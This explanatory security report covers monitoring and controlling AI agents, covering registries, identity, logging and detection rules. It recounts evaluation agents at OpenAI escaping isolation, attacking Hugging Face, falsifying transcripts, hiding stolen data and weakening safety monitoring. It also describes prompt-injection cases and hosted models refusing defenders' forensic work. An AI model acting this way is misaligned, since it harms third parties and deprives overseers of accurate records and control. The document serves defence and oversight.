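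OpenAI therefore now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. At Saturday's average rate, the agents would have taken about 320 more actions in the hour this allows. But on 27 June, the team would have had to show that the run was harmless before letting it continue.

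### What METR and Redwood found

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposedly isolated from one another. About 1,200 communicated on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or roughly nine a minute. More than 50 agents had joined within hours of the first message. A rule that counted writes to Artifactory might have detected the board well before Saturday, because agents only needed to install packages from Artifactory.

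Hugging Face, working from the commands it recovered, believed the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. The difference would affect a search for other targets, because an agent looking for information about scoring may look in different places from one looking for answers.

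In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of what they did, always on a small scale. OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read. A SOC that relies on an agent's transcript still needs an independent record to compare it with.

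METR worked within several limits:

- The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The training incidents in May, the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's own response were outside their scope, so they did not check OpenAI's claim about the earlier page.
- They depended on data from OpenAI, chiefly the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which missed a small fraction of the activity.
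- There was too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR reports that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without the text noting it.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

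### Reconstructing the attack with AI

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's investigators retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside server used as the base. With this unusual evidence, they could match the commands in the logs with records from Hugging Face's own systems.

Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split, encrypted and compressed their data. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets investigators eventually recovered. They found the rest after working out the encryption key. Hatagale reports that the agents had leaked this key in their own logs. SANS says the logs were also full of misleading material, such as long passages of agents' musings and benchmark code that resembled real malware.

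Hugging Face gave the log of more than 17,000 events to AI analysis agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but it has an interest in that comparison and does not describe a manual analysis to support it. As noze observes, no independent forensic team has confirmed the reconstruction, and METR's warning about unreliable AI analysts applies here too. Still, the agents addressed a problem that Hugging Face itself identified, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026): AI attackers greatly increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

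The first models Hugging Face tried refused much of the work. Investigators had to submit real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hatagale and noze identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) also describes the switch. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

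Hugging Face has shared its experience with the providers, but does not consider this an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider that relaxed its rules for anyone claiming to investigate an attack would also help attackers. It could exempt verified defenders, but SANS considers an exception process no substitute for a fallback model that the organisation has already tested. Hugging Face also recommends having a fallback model ready before an incident. An organisation can test a model on the logs of an old attack, and will need suitable hardware and staff who can run it.

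### Signals and delays

In the last column of this table, "Stated" marks a measure that one of the two companies has announced or described, and "Inference" marks a conclusion drawn from the timeline.

| Signal | When seen | When acted on | What would have shortened the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet | Around 26 May | No action reported | Inference: a duty to report such behaviour to the security team |
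| OpenAI: port sweep from an ExploitGym run | 27 June | 5 July, when responders took Artifactory offline | Stated: pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| OpenAI: unauthorised Artifactory account and plug-ins | 5 July | 5 to 6 July, but evaluations resumed on 7 July | Inference: keep evaluations off until leaders know how the agents behaved as well as which flaw they used |
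| OpenAI: agents' written reasoning about their plans | Not monitored at the time | 19 July, after a different alert | Stated: monitoring of reasoning, which OpenAI estimates would have paged staff over a day before the breach |
| Hugging Face: combined signals from its SIEM and other tools | During the intrusion; the first disclosure gives no time | 13 July, when the team cut network access | Stated: page a responder within minutes on any day. Inference: raise the severity automatically when several tools flag the same incident |
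| Hugging Face's public disclosure, as a warning to OpenAI | 16 July | 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Inference: search the agents' outgoing traffic for the victim's addresses at once |
| OpenAI: unusual identity-related API calls | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37, when responders began stopping the runs | Stated: tools that halt all runs of one evaluation quickly. Inference: suspend the affected accounts while staff investigate |

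## Finding the agents and recording what they do

OpenAI had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet it recognised them only a week after the attack ended. Many organisations start from a worse position because they have no complete list of their agents. Connecting two systems used to require an engineer to read the documentation and write the code. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that employees can now make these connections themselves, often with MCP servers from community registries, and that nobody checks or traces how data then moves between the systems. In one of their examples, a product manager connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, her email and the customer support system to save time on daily tasks. The agent can now read much of the company's data, and the security team may not know the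 agent exists.

### Finding unregistered agents

No single log lists every agent, but most SOCs already collect records that reveal many of them.

Identity records cover service accounts, API keys and the permissions employees have granted to outside applications. An employee who lets an agent read her mailbox usually approves the access on a consent screen, and the identity provider records the grant. A search of these grants misses an agent that uses the employee's own password or an open browser session.

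Network records show which machines contact model providers. A laptop that does so in the afternoon may belong to someone using a chatbot, while a server that does so every few seconds all night is more likely to be running an agent. These records don't reveal models that run on the organisation's own hardware.

EDR software can search each machine for the programs of known agents and for configuration files that list MCP servers. This search can find some connections that network monitoring cannot. Errico and colleagues explain that in one MCP transport, the agent's program starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, so messages between the two never cross the network. However, the search covers only machines with EDR installed.

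Some agents run entirely on a software vendor's computers, as a feature of a sales or support application. The application's administrator settings show whether the feature is on and which other applications it can reach. Invoices and expense claims can also reveal subscriptions that the IT department never approved.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents that are running. Suppose the example organisation's registry lists its 2,000 agents and a search finds another 100. If the unlisted agents are as active as the listed ones, they make 50,000 tool calls a day that nobody monitors. The comparison can also reveal a registered agent with no recent activity. Its owner may have retired it without cancelling its credentials, or its logging may have failed.

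The agencies would deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. This works where a system checks the registry before granting access, but it cannot stop an agent that logs in as an employee. A sudden ban would also interrupt useful work and encourage employees to hide their agents. A gentler approach is to block unregistered agents from sensitive systems immediately and give owners a deadline to register agents used elsewhere.

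### What the registry holds

A registry entry should contain what an analyst needs when an alert about the agent arrives. The entry below is for a customer support agent in the example organisation.

| Field | Example | Use during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support, with a deputy for nights and weekends | Tells the analyst whether the behaviour is expected |
| Purpose | Answers support tickets and drafts refunds for approval | Gives a standard for judging each action |
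| Tools | Ticket system, data warehouse and email, each with publisher and version | Shows which agents use a tool that turns out to be malicious |
| Permissions | Read customer records, write drafts, no payments | Limits the search for possible damage |
| Model | Provider, model name and version | Shows which agents a faulty model affects |
| Off switch | Command that halts all its sessions, and the staff who may use it | Saves responders from looking for the procedure or the authority |

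The tool's version matters because a supplier can change a server after users start to trust it. The publisher matters because names can mislead. When Errico and colleagues wrote their paper, Slack had no official MCP server, but a public package index offered two unofficial ones with official-sounding names. The MCP registry offers little protection because it only requires publishers to prove they own a code repository or domain, and does not review code or scan for malware. Errico and colleagues recommend that organisations keep private registries of approved servers.

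Sub-agents complicate the registry because they may exist for only a few seconds. The parent agent's entry can list the kinds of sub-agent it may start and their maximum permissions. The agent's program can give each sub-agent an identifier when it starts and log that identifier with the sub-agent's actions.

### Agents that look like people

A customer database's audit log records that the account j.ortiz has exported 5,000 customer records. Ortiz works in customer support, and his AI agent uses his login. The agent ran the export, but the log entry would be identical if Ortiz had run it himself. When an analyst phones him, he says he was in a meeting, so the SOC suspects a stolen password and starts looking for an intruder. The SOC changes his password, but the agent may still have a valid access token that lets it continue.

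If the agent had its own identity, the log would name support-agent-0417, and the analyst could look up its owner and how to shut it off. If 40 agents share one service account, its log cannot show which of them ran the export, and disabling the account stops all 40. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that attackers can steal static, shared or badly protected keys and then impersonate the trusted agent. They want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

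Separate identities also make it easier to judge what is normal. Ortiz may open 30 customer records a day and his agent 500. If they share an account, his activity hides changes in the agent's, and the agent's volume makes the account look abnormal for a person.

### Recording who an agent acts for

An agent identity shows which agent acted, but an investigator also needs to know who asked it to. In the agencies' example, the insider is outside the privileged IT group but gets an update agent to delete firewall logs, which the agent's permissions allow. The audit log would identify only the update agent, whose legitimate work includes changing files. To find the insider, an investigator needs a delegation record, which shows who gave the agent its authority, for what task, with what permissions and until when.

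An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for access tokens, lets a token name the user as its subject and the agent as its actor, and list any earlier actors. If Ortiz asks a coordinating agent for help, which passes the work to support-agent-0417, the database can record all three. An application that logs only the account name will still not record this chain of delegation.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design for agents that work in banks' SOCs. Every task starts with a "Security Context", a record that includes the user, their role, the tools allowed, the task's origin and an expiry time. The system refuses any tool call or data request that arrives without this record and logs which rule the request broke. Components can narrow the permissions they pass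 on but never broaden them.

The origin field distinguishes a task that a person typed from one that an alert, a schedule or another program started. A scheduled task has no user present, so its record needs to name the person who set it up. The design is a proposal with a test plan, and its authors do not claim that it works in production. The Security Context also names the user but no agent, so an investigator would need other records to follow work from a parent agent to its sub-agents. The six agencies also want that link recorded, and would let agents delegate only with approval, an expiry time and "recorded grant chains".

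### Short-lived credentials

The agencies also recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. In the intrusion that Sysdig recorded, about an hour passed between the attacker's first search for credentials and the first use of a stolen cloud key. A key that lasted 30 minutes would have expired by then, although an attacker who still controlled the server might have been able to request a new one.

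Short-lived credentials also help monitoring. If the identity system issues a new token for each session and logs the token's identifier, any application that records the identifier links its log entries to a single session. With a permanent key, analysts can trace an entry only to the agent, which may have used the key in hundreds of sessions. The extra logins add records, but each one is small.

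### Where to record an agent's actions

An organisation can record an agent's activity in six places, but each misses some of it. A gateway here is a proxy that forwards requests and can log them.

| Recording point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between agents and models | Instructions, context, the model's replies and the tool calls it requests | What a tool actually did, and traffic to models that bypasses the gateway |
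| Agent framework, the program around the model | Order of model and tool calls, sub-agents, memory and summaries | What a command did after it started |
| Tool gateway, between agents and MCP servers or APIs | Arguments, results and decisions to allow or refuse a call | Commands the agent runs directly on its own machine |
| Operating system, usually through EDR | Processes, files and connections | The instruction behind them, and effects on other machines |
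| Network | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Most encrypted content, and activity inside one machine |
| Identity and application audit logs | Logins, permission changes and records changed or read | The reason for an action, and often reads, which many applications don't log |

Errico and colleagues describe an attack that shows how these records fit together. A customer files a support ticket asking the agent to collect logs from every data warehouse it can reach, compress them and upload them to an outside address, supposedly to help with debugging. If the agent complies, the model gateway records the ticket's text and the requested calls, and the agent framework records their order. The tool gateway and the warehouse's audit log both record the query. The operating system's records show the compression program and the new file, and the network log shows a large upload to an unfamiliar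 address.

Support agents routinely query data warehouses and programs routinely compress files, so any one of those records alone would give an analyst little reason for concern. An analyst who had all of them could follow the attack from the ticket to the upload.

To join the records, the organisation needs to send an identifier with each request. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents a software package that puts a trace identifier in the metadata of each MCP message, so that the records of the agent's program and the MCP server form a single trace. A server outside the organisation can ignore the identifier or attach it to a false record, so a matching identifier does not prove that a record is genuine.

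OpenAI's planned monitoring of its research agents depends on reading their chain of thought, and the six agencies recommend monitoring reasoning as well as actions. But a company that rents a model may receive only a summary of the reasoning or none at all, in which case it has to rely more heavily on the tool calls.

An organisation that cannot set up all six recording points at once should probably start with the tool gateway and the audit logs of its most sensitive applications. Both record what the agent did, and the agent normally has no control over them. A coding agent that can run any command could still bypass the tool gateway by contacting a service directly, so the firewall has to block that route.

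### Matching the agent's request to its effect

Even a complete trace can leave out the harmful part of an action. Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests with "make test", but an attacker has altered the test script to also read a cloud key from the user's home directory and send it to an outside server. The agent's trace contains the command and the result "12 passed". The EDR records include a process that opened a credentials file and made a connection, but do not link either event to the agent's task.

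Research tools try to join the two by watching the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. On Linux, these tools use eBPF, which lets small programs run safely inside the kernel. They work in three steps:

1. A hook on the encryption library copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the replies after decryption. This captures the instructions and requested tool calls without any change to the agent.
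2. Other hooks record each new process, opened file and network connection.
3. The tool joins the two sets of records by time and by process ancestry, meaning which process started which.

In the example, the process that read the cloud key descends from the one that ran "make test". The tool can therefore list the file access under that tool call, and an analyst can see that a routine test opened a credentials file.

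The method fails in several situations. If the agent asks a job scheduler to run a command, the new process descends from the scheduler, so its ancestry no longer leads back to the agent. Timing becomes ambiguous when an agent makes several calls at once or leaves a program running in the background. An agent with administrator rights might switch the hooks off. Nothing in the local kernel shows what a cloud application did with a request. The hooks also copy passwords and private messages before encryption, so the tool's own records need strong protection.

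According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Uber runs a production system that reconstructs the full causal chain of each agent's actions in more than 200,000 sessions a day. That figure measures the system's capacity and does not show how often its reconstructions are correct.

### One tool call as a structured event

For a SIEM to use these records, each tool call needs a fixed set of fields. This is how the example organisation might record the export of customer records after giving the agent its own identity:

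```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:14:07.312Z",
  "agent_id": "support-agent-0417",
  "delegating_user": "j.ortiz",
  "session_id": "session-88213",
  "parent_agent_id": "support-coordinator-02",
  "tool": "customer_db.export",
  "arguments": {
    "table": "customers",
    "columns": ["name", "email"],
    "limit": 5000
  },
  "result": {
    "status": "success",
    "rows": 5000,
    "content_reference": "evidence-88213-42"
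  },
  "policy_decision": {
    "outcome": "allow",
    "rule": "support-read-12"
  }
}
```

The arguments matter as much as the tool's name, because the same tool could export one record or 5,000. The policy decision shows that a rule allowed the call, so the organisation has to fix the rule as well as investigate the agent. The event leaves out the customers' names and email addresses but includes a reference to where the organisation stores them.

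Two open standards cover parts of this event. OpenTelemetry standardises how software reports its activity, mainly so that engineers can find faults and slow steps. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security records. The table compares the event with OpenTelemetry's agent and tool fields, and with the fields OCSF has added for AI.

| Field in the event | OpenTelemetry | OCSF's AI fields |
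|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of each step | The event's ordinary time field |
| Agent identity | `gen_ai.agent.id`, in the agent's record | An "Agent" role and the name of an application or service |
| Delegating user | None | None |
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, in the agent's record | `message_context.uid` |
| Parent agent | None, but the trace links each step to the one that started it | None, though a role can mark an orchestrator |
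| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | A "Tool" role, without a dedicated name field |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, off by default | None |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, off by default | None |
| Policy decision | None | None |

The OpenTelemetry column combines two documents. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines how to record a tool call, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines how to record an agent's run. The tool record has no field for the agent's identity, so a SIEM that receives only tool records cannot be used to identify which agent made a call. The organisation has to join the two records through the trace or copy the agent's identity into the tool record.

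OpenTelemetry also defines an MCP session identifier. Since the current version of MCP has no sessions, this field cannot replace the organisation's own session number.

### The state of the two standards

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. According to Greptime's version history (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field name `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and every later version up to 1.41 also changed the AI conventions.

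A detection rule that looks for an old field name may stop matching after a software update without raising an error. Two agents in one organisation can also use different names for the same field, because OpenTelemetry advises existing software to keep its old version of the field names by default. The organisation should therefore record the version with each event and translate the fields before they reach the SIEM. It should also send a test event after every update to confirm its rules still match.

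OCSF is more mature as a general format for security records, but its AI support is recent. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. A profile is a group of fields that an organisation can add to existing event types. Tenzir's documentation of the format lists only two entries in this profile, one for the model and one for the message context. The message context covers roles, a session identifier and token counts (the amount of text the model processed). An organisation has to fit the rest of the event into OCSF's general fields or add its own.

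*AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, records an agent's use of a tool as an API activity, an event type that OCSF already has. A SIEM that accepts OCSF can then store agent events alongside ordinary ones. The maintainers of OCSF have also begun working with those of OpenTelemetry to bring the two kinds of record together.

In late August 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations body, still listed OCSF as a draft and had received a paper from Russia about "critical issues" in it (ITU, 2026). AWS, whose security director led OCSF's founding, had written that the ITU would ratify it by June 2026. Organisations can use the format without ratification, but a government that requires international standards may wait for it.

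SIEM vendors are adding their own formats. Microsoft's agent event schema for Sentinel, its SIEM, is at version 0.1.0 and has no fixed list of event types because agents can do so many things. Google Cloud's *Ai* describes a record for an AI system that includes its session and owners. Because much is still changing, an organisation would do well to define its own small set of required fields and translate them into whatever format its SIEM accepts. If the standards later add a field for the delegating user, only the translation has to change.

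### How much data this produces

The example organisation's one million daily tool calls produce 4 GB of records a day at 4 KB per call, or 200 GB if it stores the full context with every call, at an average of 200 KB. Over 400 days, roughly as long as some of the intruders in Mandiant's investigations stayed hidden, that adds up to 1.6 TB or 80 TB.

Much of the larger total is repetition, because the agent's program sends the accumulated context to the model again on every call. Suppose each call in a session adds 4 KB. The model receives 4 KB on the first call, 8 KB on the second and 400 KB on the hundredth. Over 100 calls, that comes to:

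*4 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20,200 KB*

Each call averages 202 KB, but the session contains only 400 KB of unique text. If the organisation records only what each call adds, it can store the same content in about a fiftieth of the space and rebuild the context when an investigator needs it. It also has to save the standing instructions and any summary that replaces older text, or the rebuilt context will differ from what the model received. Actual savings depend on the agent, since one that reads large files adds far more than 4 KB per call.

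Many SIEM products charge by the amount of data they take in, so the full text usually belongs in cheaper storage. The SIEM needs the fields that detection rules use:

- the agent, user, session and parent agent
- the tool, the target, and key details of the arguments and result, such as the number of rows
- the policy decision, and any error
- logins and changes to permissions
- a reference to the full text

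For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the full text of instructions, inputs and outputs separately and putting a reference in the event. By default, its instrumentation should not record this text at all, and recording tool arguments and results is also optional. An organisation that keeps the default settings may see that an agent called the database's export tool but not what it exported.

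Engineers also often keep only a small sample of traces, which is enough to measure how fast a system runs but does not suit security. If the organisation kept a random 1% of calls, it would have a 99% chance of losing the record of any single harmful call, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It should keep a short event for every call and save space by storing less of the full text.

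Storage also affects response time. The cheapest archives can take hours to return a file, which is too slow for an analyst deciding whether to stop an agent. Keeping the last 30 days of full context in faster storage would take 6 TB at 200 GB a day, or about 120 GB without the repetition.

### Removing secrets and personal data

An agent's records can contain passwords, customer details and employees' private instructions. Anyone who breaks into the log store could use the passwords to get into other systems. The organisation should therefore remove secrets from the records before storing them or sharing them with a monitoring vendor.

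Software can find many secrets by their format, since API keys often begin with a known prefix. It can then replace each one with a code calculated from the secret and a separate key. The same secret always produces the same code, so an investigator can tell that two agents used the same stolen password without seeing the password itself. This method misses secrets in unfamiliar formats and those that an agent has encrypted or split into parts, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Using credentials that expire quickly reduces the damage from any secrets the software misses.

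OpenTelemetry lets software edit the content before recording it, or remove sensitive text later as the records pass through a collector. Editing inside the agent's program keeps secrets from leaving the machine, but an attacker who controls the program could switch the editing off. A collector on another machine is harder to tamper with but receives the original text. Doing both is safer but requires maintaining two sets of rules.

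Personal data needs different treatment, because investigators sometimes have to know which customer was affected. The organisation can keep customer details out of the SIEM and store them where only a few investigators have access. Fatouros and colleagues propose a design that does this. In their example, an analysis of a suspicious email requesting a transfer of €184,000 points to the stored message instead of copying it. Investigators with permission can open the message, and the organisation has fewer copies to delete when the retention period ends.

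Wang advises organisations to write a policy before they start recording content. The policy should cover which systems may record it, what they remove, where the data may go, how long it stays there and who can read it. Employees should know about the recording, since a complete record of an agent's instructions also contains a lot of detail about the person who gave them.

### Protecting the records from the agents

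In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing routine tasks. That report and the altered transcripts that METR found at OpenAI give strong reason to keep an agent's records out of its reach.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. The agent's program still has to report its activity, so it should send events to a collector that can add records but cannot change or delete them. The agent also shouldn't hold credentials for the log store or be able to change the collector's settings. The agencies recommend holding any request from the agent to delete a log until a person approves it.

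These controls protect records after they arrive, but a hijacked program can still send a false event or none at all, so the organisation needs independent records to compare with the agent's own. Suppose an agent's framework logs 500 database calls in a day, the tool gateway logs 512, and the database logs 530 queries under the same identity. If each call normally produces one query, the framework missed 12 calls and another 18 queries bypassed the gateway. The agent may have contacted the database directly, or someone may have stolen its credentials.

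Small differences often have harmless causes, such as repeated requests after an error or records that arrive late. The organisation can measure the usual difference for each agent and investigate larger ones. The comparison is useful only if the sources are independent. A tool gateway that copies its entries from the agent's reports would repeat any false information in them.

Missing records warrant a separate alert. If an agent's credentials are still in use but its events have stopped, the logging may have broken or someone may have turned it off. At 30 calls a minute, five minutes without events could hide 150 actions. If each logging program sent a regular signal and numbered its events in sequence, the SIEM could detect both a complete stop and a single gap.

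Cryptography can reveal whether log records have been changed. Each record can include a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the record before it. If someone changes an old record, its code no longer matches the one in the next record. An attacker who controls the entire log could recalculate every code, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest code to a system with different administrators.

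In a newer approach, the hardware produces evidence of which software was running. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII developed TRACE, an open standard for verifiable evidence from running agents, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*). The six agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Such proof could expose an attacker who had replaced the agent's program or removed its logging, but not an agent that had followed instructions in a malicious support ticket, because that agent would still be running its approved code.

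## Detecting harmful agent activity

An organisation that keeps these records still needs software to find the few that show harm, and it can use four methods. A fixed rule tests a single event, while a sequence rule looks for several events in order. A baseline compares an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. A model-based monitor uses a language model or classifier to assess whether an agent's trace is harmful. Each method makes different mistakes, so most organisations will need more than one.

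### Fixed rules on single events

A fixed rule compares the fields of one record with a condition and raises an alert if they match. In the example organisation, a rule might match any call to `customer_db.export` with a limit above 1,000. Checking a record takes milliseconds and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the SIEM, and an analyst can see exactly why the rule fired.

Fixed rules work best when the harm has a recognisable form. Uber, for example, scans the prompts its employees send to coding agents for text that looks like a password or key. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) reports that the scan found 206 real credentials and raised six false alarms across hundreds of thousands of sessions. The paper does not report how many credentials the scan missed.

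Harmful commands are harder to recognise because agents use the same commands for ordinary work. *AgentBouncer* (2026) compares several defences for software engineering agents, including a set of static rules called AgentSpec. One rule interfered with the Python interpreter, which these agents use constantly for small scripts and tests, so 25.87% of harmless tool calls failed. With AgentSpec in place, 28.82% of attacks still succeeded. The rules detected no malicious tools, because the calls to them contained nothing suspicious.

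An organisation can also plant fake tools and credentials. These have no legitimate use, so a fixed rule can treat any agent that touches them as suspect. In *AgentShield* (2026), decoys and a check on tool inputs caught 90.7 to 100% of successful attacks on agents running commercial models. With one of those models, 485 tests of normal use produced no false alarms. However, all the tests used a single benchmark, and an attacker who knows which real record to ask for may never touch a decoy.

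### Rules on sequences

Reading a web page, reading a password and contacting a new server are all routine steps for a coding agent. Together they may be a theft. The writer Simon Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta", which Errico and colleagues define as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A sequence rule can look for an agent that uses all three:

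```
for each session:
    untrusted_at = none
    secret_at = none

    for each event, in time order:
        if event reads content from outside the organisation:
            untrusted_at = event.time

        if event reads a secret and untrusted_at is set:
            secret_at = event.time

        if event connects to a destination that
           this agent has not used in the last 30 days
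           and secret_at is set
           and event.time - secret_at < 30 minutes:
               raise an alert listing the three events
```

The table runs the rule on two invented sessions of a coding agent.

| Time | Harmful session | Harmless session |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the README file of an outside project. The rule sets `untrusted_at`. | Reads a customer's bug report. The rule sets `untrusted_at`. |
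| 10:00:20 | Reads a cloud key from the user's home directory. The rule sets `secret_at`. | Reads the password for the company's test server. The rule sets `secret_at`. |
| 10:00:24 | Connects to an address it has never used. **The rule raises an alert.** | Connects to the test server, which it also used yesterday. No alert. |

The rule needs a session identifier, labels for untrusted content and secrets, and a list of each agent's recent destinations. The SIEM has to store two timestamps per session, which takes little memory. If it examines events as they arrive, it can raise the alert within seconds of the connection, though the agent may already have sent the key by then.

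The same rule would raise a false alert if a user asked the agent to set up a new payment service, because the agent would read the provider's documentation, read the new key and contact the provider for the first time. The rule would also miss a theft if the agent read the key before the README, because it requires the opposite order. Dropping that requirement would catch this case but add false alerts from agents that read their keys at the start of every task. The rule would also miss a theft if the agent handed the key to a sub-agent, unless it followed the link between parent and sub-agent.

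Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote and tested five general rules that require approval before a risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. They replayed recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office tasks and encounter planted instructions meant to redirect them. The rules fired on 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and on 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In 52.4% of the attacks, the first alert came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call.

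The recorded sessions contained no approvals, so the rules fired on every risky action. On banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because paying people is part of the job. A better rule has to check where the payment details came from. Kekatos and colleagues describe two sessions with the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the harmless session, the account number belongs to a supplier the user has paid before, while in the harmful one it appears only in an attacker's email.

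A rule that fires only on payments to unfamiliar accounts separates these two sessions. For payments alone, it reduced alerts on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. That trade is worthwhile, but the harmless group had only 25 runs, and a rule that fires on about a quarter of harmless runs is still too noisy to use alone.

*Sapien* (2026) also found that remembering earlier steps helps. Its rules stopped 93.2 to 95.2% of AgentDojo attacks, compared with 82.7 to 86.8% for a fixed list of allowed tools. Both did worse on a second benchmark, where the attacks used tools that the user's own task required. In the full test, the rules stopped 64.6% of these attacks and the fixed list stopped 32.4%. Most of the attacks that got through differed from legitimate work only in their meaning, which a rule cannot check.

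### Baselines of normal behaviour

A baseline is a statistical description of what an agent normally does. An organisation builds and uses one in four steps:

1. Record several measures of the agent's activity for a few weeks, such as calls per hour, records opened and new destinations.
2. Calculate the usual range of each measure.
3. Compare each new hour or day with that range.
4. Raise an alert when a measure falls outside it.

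Suppose support-agent-0417 opens an average of 500 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 50. An alert set three standard deviations above the average would fire at 650 records. An attacker who used the agent to copy an extra 100 records a day would stay below that level and have 3,000 of them after a month. But a product recall could bring in enough customer questions to trigger the alert when the agent was working normally.

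False alerts also increase with the number of measures. If daily activity followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of days would exceed the limit by chance. Across 2,000 agents, that would mean about three false alerts a day for one measure and 54 for twenty. Real activity usually has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the actual number would probably be higher.

The method takes little computation, but it is slow because it has to wait for a period to end. With hourly totals, an agent making 30 calls a minute could make up to 1,800 before the comparison. Shorter periods give faster results but more false alerts. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) avoids the wait by comparing each call with recorded legitimate runs and checking where the call's arguments came from. It passes unclear cases to a language model.

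A baseline also becomes outdated when the agent's job, model or tools change. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) measured a similar problem in classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both attacks and normal work. One classifier, which used the order of an agent's tool calls, flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when all the tools were familiar. When the researchers hid every tool's name, it flagged 73.7%. Hiding some of the names during training kept the figure below about 7%, so developers can reduce the problem by planning for new tools. An organisation should still check its detector against recent normal sessions whenever it gives an agent another MCP server.

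### Monitors that read traces

A model-based monitor can assess whether an action makes sense for the task. Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and uses it to check whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. For example, the model should detect such a goal if the user asked for a summary of a bug report and the agent is reading cloud keys. AlignmentCheck flags the session if the model detects such a goal at any step.

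AlignmentCheck does not show its monitor the results of tool calls, so text that an attacker plants in a web page never reaches the monitor directly. A monitor that reads everything has more evidence, but its model might follow the planted instructions too.

Uber's detector uses two models to save money. The first screens each session and clears the obviously harmless ones. The second investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack techniques and the company's policies. Li and colleagues report that checking a task takes 18.5 seconds and costs $0.024 on average, and that a typical task involves 28.5 tool calls. At that price, checking the example organisation's million daily tool calls would cost about $840 a day.

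An agent that makes 30 calls a minute makes about nine in 18.5 seconds. But Uber's software collects traces from employees' machines once an hour, so the agent could have made 1,800 calls before the detector received the first one. Collecting traces more often would save far more time than using a faster model.

A trace can also lack the evidence the monitor needs. *AgentBouncer* found that a check limited to the trace missed malicious tools and poisoned code repositories, which did their damage outside it. Another defence watched system events while tools ran and wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless ones. In 29 of its 36 false alarms, it had compared an event with an outdated tool call, so better matching of requests to their effects would have prevented most of them.

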